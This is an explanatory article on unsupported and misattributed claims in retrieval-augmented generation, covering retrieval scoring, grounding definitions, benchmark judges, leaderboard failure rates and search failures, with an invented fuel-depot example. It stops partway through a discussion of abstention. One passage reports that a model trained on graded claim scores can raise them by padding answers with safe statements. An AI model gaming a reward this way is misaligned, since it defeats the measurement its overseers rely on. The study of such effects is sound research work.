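# Unsupported Claims in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

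## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as an unsupported claim

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search selects documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Companies use RAG to apply a general-purpose model to files that were not in its training data. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) counts RAG among the techniques behind many of today's industrial applications.

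Retrieval-augmented generation systems still make claims that their documents do not support, and some of these claims carry citations to real documents that do not support them. Researchers and vendors tend to call all of these errors "hallucination", which has no consensus definition, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out. Telling these errors apart requires some knowledge of how the system produces an answer.

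### From query to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method and gave it its name. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into passages of 100 words, which came to 21 million passages. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the content of the text. A companion network did the same for the query. The retriever, as the search component is called in the field, then scored every passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way:

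$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $z$ is a passage, and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$ are their vectors. The system kept the highest-scoring passages (five or ten during training), joined them to the query, and passed the result to a language model with 400 million parameters.

Current systems use far larger models, and many add keyword search or a filtering step, but the order of work is the same. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, calls retrieval and generation the hallmarks of any such pipeline.

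In an invented example, an analyst asks a RAG system what is happening at a fuel depot. The system has already split its collection of field reports into passages and stored a vector for each. It computes a vector for the question and retrieves the two passages with the closest vectors. In report A, a local source expects fuel trucks at the depot within the week. Report B describes imagery of six trucks of unknown type at the depot. The system puts both passages in the prompt with an instruction to answer from them and cite them, and the model begins to write.

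It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the whole text so far, and the system picks one. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product. In the form that Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, with the letters changed to match those above, it reads:

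$$P(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, z)$$

The answer $y$ has $n$ tokens, and $z$ now stands for all the text that the search supplied. Lewis and colleagues had a slightly longer expression. In one version of their system the model computed this product separately for each of the top $k$ passages and added up the results, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores:

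$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, z)$$

In the other version, each token could draw on a different passage. A system that puts all its passages into one prompt does not need to sum over them.

Neither formula requires the answer to follow from the passages, and neither has a term that compares the finished sentence with them. The passages are part of what the model conditions on, along with the query and the words already generated, and they only change the probability of the next token. With report B in the prompt, "six" becomes much more likely than "eight" after the words "imagery shows", but "eight" keeps some probability. "Fuel" also keeps some probability before "trucks", especially because report A, a few lines earlier in the prompt, contains the phrase "fuel trucks". An instruction to use only the supplied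 documents can make a supported answer considerably more likely, but it is also just text that the model conditions on.

Training does not automatically make answers faithful to the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues trained their system to make the reference answers probable, without indicating which passage the answers should come from. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued that training summarisers of that period to maximise the likelihood of a reference text, word by word, did not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source.

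The model can also draw on model memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. Lewis and colleagues saw this when they asked their system for a quiz clue about Hemingway. A passage that named *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first word of the title, and then its influence faded. Without any passages, the language model could complete the title from its opening words. Memory and passage agreed in that case, but when they disagree, the formula does not determine which one prevails.

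### What retrieval was expected to cure

Lewis and colleagues listed three drawbacks of a model that answers from memory alone: its knowledge is hard to revise, the sources of its answers are hard to trace, and it may produce "hallucinations". Retrieval could ease all three. They tested the first with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. Using the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and using the 2018 edition, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the editions were swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. Replacing the documents had therefore updated the answers without any retraining. To assess factual accuracy, human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, each with one clue from the RAG system and one from the language model alone. They judged the RAG system's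 clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the language model's in 7.1%.

These were real gains, and the paper made the modest claim that the system would hallucinate less. Magesh and colleagues explain the appeal of retrieval by comparing closed-book and open-book exams. A model without documents has to recall the year of a famous judgment from imprecise memory, whereas a model with the court record in its prompt can copy the date.

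Sellers and buyers made stronger claims. Magesh and colleagues quote a Thomson Reuters executive who stated in early 2024 that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's legal products, but when Magesh and colleagues ran their own tests, they found rates well above that. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose a Google system for its roughly three million civilian and military employees, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). The War Department advertised retrieval-augmented generation among the platform's features and stated that grounding in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". By then researchers had ample evidence against such claims. *RAGTruth* (2024), for instance, contains nearly 18,000 RAG answers in which annotators marked hallucinations by hand,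 down to individual words.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "hallucination." Hu and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the documents supplied. They say RAG effectively reduces factuality hallucinations, but faithfulness hallucinations persist.

### Truth and support

A statement can be true even if the retrieved passages don't support it, and passages can also support a false statement. A model can copy an error from a passage (supported but false) or add a correct fact that none of the passages contain (unsupported but true).

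*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support through a test that a person can apply. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can work out his age from the passage, even though the passage doesn't state it. The test deliberately leaves out whether the passage itself is correct, so the quality of a source needs a separate check. Current practice makes the same distinction. In *WinSyn* (2026), an automated evaluation of business question-answering, a judge model (a language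 model) decides whether a passage supports a claim, and its instructions specify that the score measures grounding in the retrieved evidence, not factual correctness.

People disagree most about statements that are true but unsupported. Maynez and colleagues called these "factual hallucinations". One of their summarisers, given a news article on the London mayoral race that did not mention the year, correctly added "2016". They considered such additions acceptable when they were true and improved the summary. But human annotators found that over 90% of the material their summarisers added from outside the document was wrong.

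Newer models retain more facts from training, so more of what they add to the retrieved documents is true, which makes unsupported claims harder to notice. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial RAG products the same collection of documents and 1,000 factual questions. The collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and each product was asked these three times, for 54 trials per product. Google's product answered 53 times and was right 33 times, OpenAI's answered 12 times and was right 6 times, and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times and was right 6 times. None of these 74 answers had support in the documents, but an ordinary accuracy score would have credited the 45 that were right. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to rank the products, but the results do show that a system can have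 a high accuracy score even when some of its answers have no basis in the documents.

They call any such answer a "grounding violation", whether it is right or wrong, and with good reason. A model's memory is often correct on questions of public fact, but it may contain nothing correct about a company's internal files or a fresh report from the field. The same tendency to answer anyway then produces confident fabrications. A reader who sees only the answers cannot tell the 45 from the other 29.

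In 2020, Lewis and colleagues reported that their system could answer some questions correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, and they counted this as an advantage. The system was right on 11.8% of such questions, where one that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero. Some of those answers may have relied on clues in the passages, but others probably came from what the model had learned in training. Answering from memory helps in a quiz, but it is a defect when people trust an answer because it comes with documents.

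### Kinds of claim

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. A claim is supported if a careful reader would accept that it follows from the supplied passages. It is unsupported if the passages do not establish it, whether or not it is true. An unsupported claim that the passages show to be wrong is also called a contradicted claim.

Two further terms describe a claim's citation. A misattributed claim cites a real source that does not support it, and an uncited claim has no citation. Support and citation are separate properties, so one claim can need a label for each. For example, a model may omit the citation for a well-supported claim, or cite the wrong passage when another one supports the claim.

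Unsupported claims include those that the retrieved documents don't mention as well as those they contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a measure of faithfulness that counts only contradictions. Answers from the RAG systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers the model wrote without documents scored 0.978 because they had nothing to contradict. The paper rightly treats the 0.978 as an artefact, but it credits the RAG systems' high scores to a prompt that confined the model to the retrieved passages. The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because a model that freely added facts without contradicting the passages would have scored just as well.

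The older terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination" cover some of the same cases less precisely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that surveys call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that can't be verified from the source. Maynez and colleagues used "intrinsic" for material from the document that the model had misrepresented. Their examples include a summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article neither confirmed nor directly contradicted.

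Whether a claim is supported is also less clear-cut than a definition suggests. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for a company's quarterly revenue, where the document gave "total revenue" as 847.2 million dollars. One system repeated the figure, one quoted the phrase around it, one rounded it to "over 847 million", and one paraphrased. All four answers count as supported, but the paraphrase relies on an unstated assumption that "revenue" and "total revenue" are the same thing. Any answer to whether the company is doing well would need a standard that the document does not contain.

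Evaluators define unsupported claims differently. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs the judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. *WinSyn* allows a middle category of partial support and does not require the source to support common knowledge. The same answer can therefore pass in one study and fail in another.

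### Two senses of "grounded"

In computer science, an answer is grounded if it adheres to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. Magesh and colleagues note that they use the word differently. They call a response grounded if its key factual propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents, meaning law that governs the question and is still in force.

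They illustrate the scheme with the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court decision that recognised the right. It is "misgrounded", their word for misattributed, if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a decision about police questioning, and "ungrounded", or uncited, if it has no citation. If the search returned a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reported it faithfully, the response also counts as misgrounded, although a computer scientist could call it grounded.

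The wider sense covers answers that have a source but are wrong, as a reply from the legal tool Lexis+ AI shows. Asked about abortion law, the tool relied on the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to another real case that describes the standard and was never itself overturned.

Magesh and colleagues then define a hallucinated response as one that is either incorrect or misgrounded. They count a correct response without citations as incomplete rather than hallucinated, because it makes no false assertion about a source. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations, departs from both senses and counts an output as grounded if either the documents or the model's own memory supports it. Under that definition, many of the 45 true answers described above would not be errors. A hallucination rate is therefore hard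 to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### The depot summary, claim by claim

Suppose that the system in the depot example returns a summary with five claims.

| Claim | Citation | Support | Fault in the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A source expected fuel trucks at the depot. | Report A | Supported | None |
| 2. Six trucks are at the depot. | Report B | Supported | None |
| 3. The fuel trucks have arrived. | Report B | Unsupported | Misattributed |
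| 4. The depot supplies a named brigade. | None | Unsupported | Uncited |
| 5. Imagery shows eight trucks. | Report B | Contradicted | Misattributed |

Claims 1 and 2 pass the "according to" test, though a strict judge might object to the present tense in claim 2, since the imagery shows only where the trucks were when the picture was taken. Claim 5 fails because the numbers contradict it, and it is the only one of the five that a measure limited to contradictions would catch.

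Claim 3 is the most deceptive. It treats the unidentified trucks in report B as the fuel trucks expected in report A. This inference is natural and may be correct, but the two reports together do not establish that the fuel has arrived, because report A records only that fuel trucks were expected and report B does not specify the type of truck. An analyst who checks the citation to report B will find trucks at the depot and may stop there.

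Claim 4 could also be true. The link between depot and brigade may have been in the model's training data, in which case *HalluHard* would accept the claim as grounded. But neither report mentions a brigade, so the analyst has nothing to check the claim against.

Even claim 1 is safe only in the computer scientist's sense. If a later report had withdrawn the local source's statement and the search had missed that report, the claim would still be faithful to report A but would rest on a withdrawn statement.

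## How unsupported claims are counted and how often current models make them

The standard method for counting unsupported claims splits an answer into claims, labels each one as supported or unsupported by the passages the model received, and computes a rate from the labels. These rates vary widely, even for the same model. In late 2025, two tests that supply the documents gave failure rates of 13.6% and 31% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The tests differed in their tasks, judges and treatment of refusals, and neither rate is very informative without those details.

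### From claims to rates

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version of the procedure to study what small language models write from memory. GPT-4.1 breaks each answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. A search then finds ten 100-word passages about the answer's subject, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether they support each claim. With RAG, evaluators need no second search, because the judge compares the claims with the passages already in the prompt.

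Suppose a test has $N$ answers, and answer $i$ contains $n_i$ claims, of which $u_i$ are unsupported. The claim-level rate is the unsupported share of all claims, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim:

$$\text{claim-level rate} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{answer-level rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[u_i \geq 1]$$

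The bold 1 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. Two further measures cover the citations:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The depot summary has five claims and four citations. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are unsupported, so the claim-level rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The answer-level rate is 1 out of 1, or 100%. The citations for claims 1 and 2 are sound, but those for claims 3 and 5 are not, so citation precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Only two of the five claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 40%. Precision alone is easy to raise. If the model had cited report A for claim 1 and nothing else, precision would have been 100% and recall 20%.

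The claim-level rate also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. "Imagery shows eight trucks" can count as one contradicted claim, or as a supported claim (imagery shows trucks) and a contradicted one (there are eight). The second split lowers the summary's rate from 60% to 50%, because three claims out of six are now unsupported. Claim 3 can also be split, into a claim that there are some trucks and a claim that they are fuel trucks, which lowers the rate to 3 out of 7, or 43%. The answer-level rate is 100% in every case.

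Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide an error. For example, a splitter might turn "The trucks came because the depot was running low" into one claim about the trucks and another about the shortage. The documents could support both claims but contain nothing about why the trucks came.

The rate of unsupported claims depends on whether evaluators pool all the claims or average the rates of individual answers. If one answer makes a single unsupported claim and another makes 19 supported claims, the pooled rate is 5% and the average rate is 50%.

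Some evaluators ask for a single verdict on the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims. Chen and colleagues do this when they train models because it lets them process answers two to four times as fast. Their training check looks only for contradictions. The two main public tests of grounding, described below, also give one verdict per answer, so their published scores are answer-level rates.

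### Why longer answers fail more often

If each claim has probability $p$ of being unsupported, independently of the others, then an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 3%, this comes to 14% for a summary with 5 claims, 46% for one with 20 and 78% for one with 50. A system with a claim-level error rate of only 3% can therefore put an error in almost half its one-page summaries.

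The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster, partly because some documents are harder than others. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and publishes a leaderboard of models, found consistently higher rates of faulty summaries for complex articles, such as technical manuals, than for simple ones. One error can also lead to more, because the model's earlier output stays in its prompt. *HalluHard* found that models hallucinate more in later turns of a conversation and relates this to "self-conditioning". In the depot example, once the model has written that the fuel trucks have arrived, it may then write that the depot can refuel vehicles again.

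At a given claim-level rate, fewer answers contain errors when the errors are clustered. Suppose that each summary makes 20 claims, and that 30% of the claims are unsupported in summaries of one document in ten, while none are in the others. The claim-level rate is still 3%, but only about 10% of the summaries contain an error. With 20-claim summaries, a 3% claim-level rate can correspond to an answer-level rate as low as 3%, if every claim in the affected summaries is unsupported, or as high as 60%, if no summary has more than one unsupported claim. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed across summaries.

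Vectara also reports that rates generally rise with article length. Its prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries with more claims. The rise may come partly from the additional claims and partly from the difficulty of staying faithful to a long text.

The choice between the two rates also matters in training, because a model can lower its claim-level rate by adding safe statements without removing the faulty ones. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for its share of correct claims, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell by 22.8%, compared with only 1.4% under an all-or-nothing reward for the complete answer. They argue that graded scores are easier to game in this way.

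### Who decides, and how reliably

Human raters read the passages and decide whether each claim follows from them. Magesh and colleagues scored the legal answers in their study this way. The work is slow, particularly with long documents, so most large tests use automatic judges and check them against a smaller set of human labels.

One kind of automatic judge is an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first establishes the second. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, works similarly. It gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, so summaries scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both pass. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* presents the classifier as a faster and cheaper alternative to a judge model, and warns of an "echo chamber" when one language model judges the output of a similar one. Vectara has an interest in that comparison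 because it sells HHEM, but the worry about echo chambers is widespread.

Google instead uses judge models for FACTS Grounding, a test in which a model must write a long answer from one supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples and three judges. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the same documents and requests but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with slightly different instructions. A judge passes an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support, and the final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

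Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that the human raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68.

| Judge | Used in | Rejected responses caught (of 68) | Accepted responses failed (of 252) | Share of all 320 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 20 | 29 | 85% |
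| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The newer judges catch more faulty responses, but their verdicts on individual answers are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the responses that people had rejected. Of the 115 responses that GPT-5 rejected, people had accepted 69. Both judges agreed with the human raters less often (76% and 72% of the time) than a judge that passed everything would have (79%). Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected responses and so penalises a judge that passes everything. Both judges scored about 65 out of 100 on this measure.

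Some of the disagreement may come from rater error, since a person can easily miss a wrong detail in a long document. Contradictions may also be easier to judge than missing support. In another test in the same suite, a judge checking image descriptions for contradictions with a list of known facts reached a macro-F1 of 78.2. The material was quite different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

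A change of judges can move the scores by more than the gap between leading models. On the same 320 responses, the three original judges passed 86% on average and the two new ones passed 70%. The leaderboard shows a similar drop. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version, a score Google reported itself. Cheng and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2% on the second. The preview and the later model may differ a little, but the new judges probably account for most of the change. In a 2026 study of automatic repair, the result also depended on which judge scored it.

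The false alarms also limit how high a model can score. GPT-5 passed 73% of the responses that people had accepted and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%, so a model whose answers all satisfied the human raters would score about 78% if those rates carried over to its answers. They don't carry over exactly, because the same reasoning predicts a score of about 42% for a model with no acceptable answers, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%. Still, the best published scores are in the mid-seventies, and the remaining quarter is not a reliable count of real errors.

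Judge models may also favour their own output, so Cheng and colleagues use two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to reduce the effect. Both are also on the December 2025 leaderboard, where they came second and third in grounding. There is no sign of a general bonus for other models from the judges' developers, as OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%.

### Questions and refusals

The measured rate of unsupported claims depends on the task. For FACTS Grounding, human writers composed requests for answers, summaries and rewrites based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The writers were told to avoid requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Requests that need these skills are common in professional work, and a test that included them would probably produce more errors.

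Vectara's leaderboard tests models only on summarization. After the leading models reached similar scores, Vectara replaced its original collection of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, about half of them complex and some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara reports much higher rates of unsupported claims on the new collection than on the old one, so scores from before and after the change can't be used to show a trend.

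Its prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer." A summary that draws a reasonable conclusion from the article can therefore violate this instruction, even though a reader applying the "according to" test might accept the summary.

Results also depend on how a benchmark treats refusals and evasive answers. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports an answer rate separately. In FACTS Grounding, an evasive answer counts as a failure even when everything in it is true. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to summarise the main reasons for a fall in revenue and replies that the company "faced challenges". *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced the test, already had this rule, because otherwise a model could score well by making very few specific claims.

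Suppose a model receives 100 documents, refuses to answer for 40 of them and makes an unsupported claim in 6 of its 60 answers. Vectara's method, which excludes refusals, gives a hallucination rate of 10%. If refusals count as failures, as in FACTS Grounding, the failure rate is 46%. Excluding refusals has a smaller effect on Vectara's published ranking of the top 25 models, because it included only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

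On FACTS Search, a companion test that scores the correctness of short answers found with a search engine, which of two models comes out ahead depends on how unanswered questions are counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 22.2% of the questions and was right on 89.7% of those it attempted, the highest share of any model. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 4.4% and was right on 87.6% of its attempts. When unanswered questions count as wrong, Gemini leads by 83.8% to 69.8%. An analyst who can look elsewhere for the answer may well prefer the model that declines more often.

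### Rates for recent models

The table below gives the share of answers that failed, for each of three tests. The FACTS Grounding column shows 100% minus the published accuracy and counts evasive answers as failures. Its figures come from Cheng and colleagues (December 2025), with margins of about ±2 percentage points, except the one for GPT-5.2. That figure comes from The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which on 25 March 2026 reported GPT-5.2 leading the test with a score of 76.17%.

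The HHEM leaderboard column gives the share of summaries that Vectara's classifier rejected in the first results on the new articles, from late 2025. The last column comes from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). FaithJudge is a judge model whose prompt contains examples of errors that people have marked. A dash means the sources above give no figure.

| Model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | HHEM leaderboard | FaithJudge |
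|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | – | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | – | 6.26% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | over 10% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | – | 11.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 3.3% | – |

GPT-4.1 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge, but both models' failure rates were four to five times as high on FACTS Grounding as on FaithJudge. Two models may therefore keep the same ranking across tests even when their failure rates change greatly. A buyer who reads that a model hallucinates "6% of the time" still knows little about how often it will do so on their own documents.

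A model can have a high failure rate per answer even when few of its claims are unsupported. If Gemini 3 Pro's answers in FACTS Grounding had 20 claims each, with independent errors and no evasive answers, its 31% failure rate would mean that about 1.8% of its claims were unsupported. Google doesn't publish a claim-level rate for the test, and the true figure depends on how long the answers are and how the errors cluster.

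Newer models are not reliably better at keeping to a document. GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than the margins of error. How well a model answers from memory is evidently a poor guide to how well it keeps to its sources. Despite its lower grounding score, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly on the suite's test of model memory, against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 30.6% of the memory questions correctly but scored 62.1% in grounding, while o3 scored 57.1% on memory and 36.2% in grounding.

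On Vectara's leaderboard, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, and several well-known reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had rates above 10%. The reasoning models' rates may be higher because they draw more of the inferences the prompt forbids, but the leaderboard does not test this.

These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 by the time the newsletter put GPT-5.2 in first place. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score by only about two points, roughly the margin of error on that score. All 13 scores that LLM Stats lists for the first version of FACTS Grounding were reported by the laboratories themselves. For the newer suite, Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some of the examples private and leaves the testing to Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions. This makes it harder for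 a developer to train a model on the test, though Google still designed the test and built one of the two judges.

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard measure only the writing step of a RAG system. Each gives the model one preselected document, so a poor search cannot lower the model's score, and neither checks whether a citation leads to the right passage. In the depot example, both tests would start with reports A and B already in the prompt.

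## When the search returns the wrong passages or too few

A RAG system in daily use has to find reports A and B before the model can write from them. The search may return only one of them, or passages that look similar but do not answer the question. The model often answers anyway and rarely indicates that anything was missing.

### How similarity search ranks passages

When all the vectors have length 1, the retriever's score, an inner product, equals the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the passage's. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

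Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. An analyst asks which route fuel convoys must take to the depot. The collection holds two orders on the subject, and the second replaced the first. The query has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the scores are:

$$\text{superseded order:}\quad (0.8,\ 0.6)\cdot(0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00$$

$$\text{current order:}\quad (0.8,\ 0.6)\cdot(0.6,\ 0.8) = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$$

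The superseded order may rank first because the analyst used its wording and half of the new order deals with checkpoints. If the system keeps only one passage, the model then gives the old route, with an accurate citation to a real document.

The two scores are almost equal. Under the retrieval formula of Lewis and colleagues, the superseded order would have a probability of 51% and the current one 49%, but a system that keeps only one passage drops the current order entirely. Setting a minimum score would not help, because the superseded order has the highest possible score, and any threshold that excluded it would exclude everything else too.

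Retrievers search by similarity, which is only a proxy for relevance. Developers train them to place a question close to passages that answer it, which works better than counting shared words. But a passage containing an order may match a question about whether the order is still in force, even when the answer is in a different document. The software company Redgate gives a commercial example in an article on why RAG systems fail. A question about version 3.2 of a product can bring back the page for version 3.1 because the two pages have nearly the same text.

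The search also ranks passages only relative to each other, so a system that keeps the five best will return five even if all of them are poor matches, unless its developers have set a minimum score.

### What goes wrong in the search

Some failures begin before anyone asks a question, when the system splits documents into passages. According to Redgate, most teams start with fixed-size passages, as Lewis and colleagues did. If a policy reads "Refunds are allowed unless the ticket was purchased during a promotional sale", the split can fall before "unless". When a customer asks about refunds, the search may then return the rule without the exception. The model's answer that refunds are allowed follows from the passage it received but is wrong for anyone with a promotional ticket.

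One remedy is to split documents where the subject changes. The system computes a vector for each sentence and starts a new passage wherever the vectors of two neighbouring sentences are unusually far apart. Redgate reports that this raised the share of relevant passages found by 9% at a medical equipment manufacturer, but gives no data. It would not help when a rule and its exception are in different chapters. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, most models abstained when a passage was cut short, though they often invented an answer if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge could fill the gap.

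Documents that are outdated or apply somewhere else cause a similar problem, because the passage is complete and clear but does not govern the question. The Lexis+ AI answer based on the overruled *Casey* standard is a real example. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested a similar situation with three small models. He took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne Archer instead. He placed each altered passage among four that did not contain the answer.

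The prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient. When no passage contained an answer, they answered at most 3% of the time. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name while only 3% gave the correct one. Setiawan concludes that an instruction to abstain makes the model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. An altered passage is an artificial substitute for a superseded order. The order might carry a date that reveals its age, but a passage cut from the middle may not.

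He also tried asking each model the same question without documents and abstaining when the two answers conflicted. This reduced the rate to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. It would do little for internal files, because the method relies on the passages when the model has no confident answer of its own.

A search can also return passages that are on the topic but lack the answer. In an example from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not establish where Bob was born. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) deliberately includes such passages in its test. One set stated that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but not what the surcharge covers. A reader might infer that care is free for the whole family, but the passages don't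 establish that. Claim 3 in the depot summary, that the fuel trucks have arrived, is the same kind of error. Reports A and B are both about trucks at the depot, so a search for news of the fuel would rank them highly, but neither establishes whether the fuel trucks have arrived.

Other questions need more documents than the system returns. If an answer depends on four passages and the search finds each of them 90% of the time, independently, it finds all four only 66% of the time. Questions that ask for a total are harder to answer. If twelve reports each record one convoy and the system keeps five passages, the model can count at most five convoys. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on returned text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with enough information, but raising it to 10,000 added almost nothing. On Musique, a set of questions that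 require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions still lacked enough information.

When the document needed to answer a question is missing from the collection, the search still returns the nearest passages. The resulting prompt looks the same as when the document is in the collection but the search missed it. Do Rosario and colleagues put unanswerable questions of this kind to three commercial products.

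### Why the model answers anyway

A model should abstain when the retrieved passages are inadequate, but it could continue the prompt in ways other than "The documents do not settle this." For example, passages about trucks at a depot make the model more likely to write about those trucks, whether or not the passages answer the question.

Joren and colleagues separated the failures of the search from those of the model by labelling the passages before looking at the answers. They call context sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. That answer need not be true, so passages containing errors can still be sufficient. They applied this definition by hand to 115 pairs of question and context, many of them chosen to be difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched 93% of these labels, so they used it to label the questions in their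 main test.

That test used 452 FreshQA questions about changing facts and 500 questions each from Musique and HotpotQA, where answering often requires several passages. A judge model sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. "Hallucination" here means a wrong answer, so a correct answer from the model's memory counted as correct even if no passage supported it.

- With sufficient context, models were right more often, but when they were not right they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.
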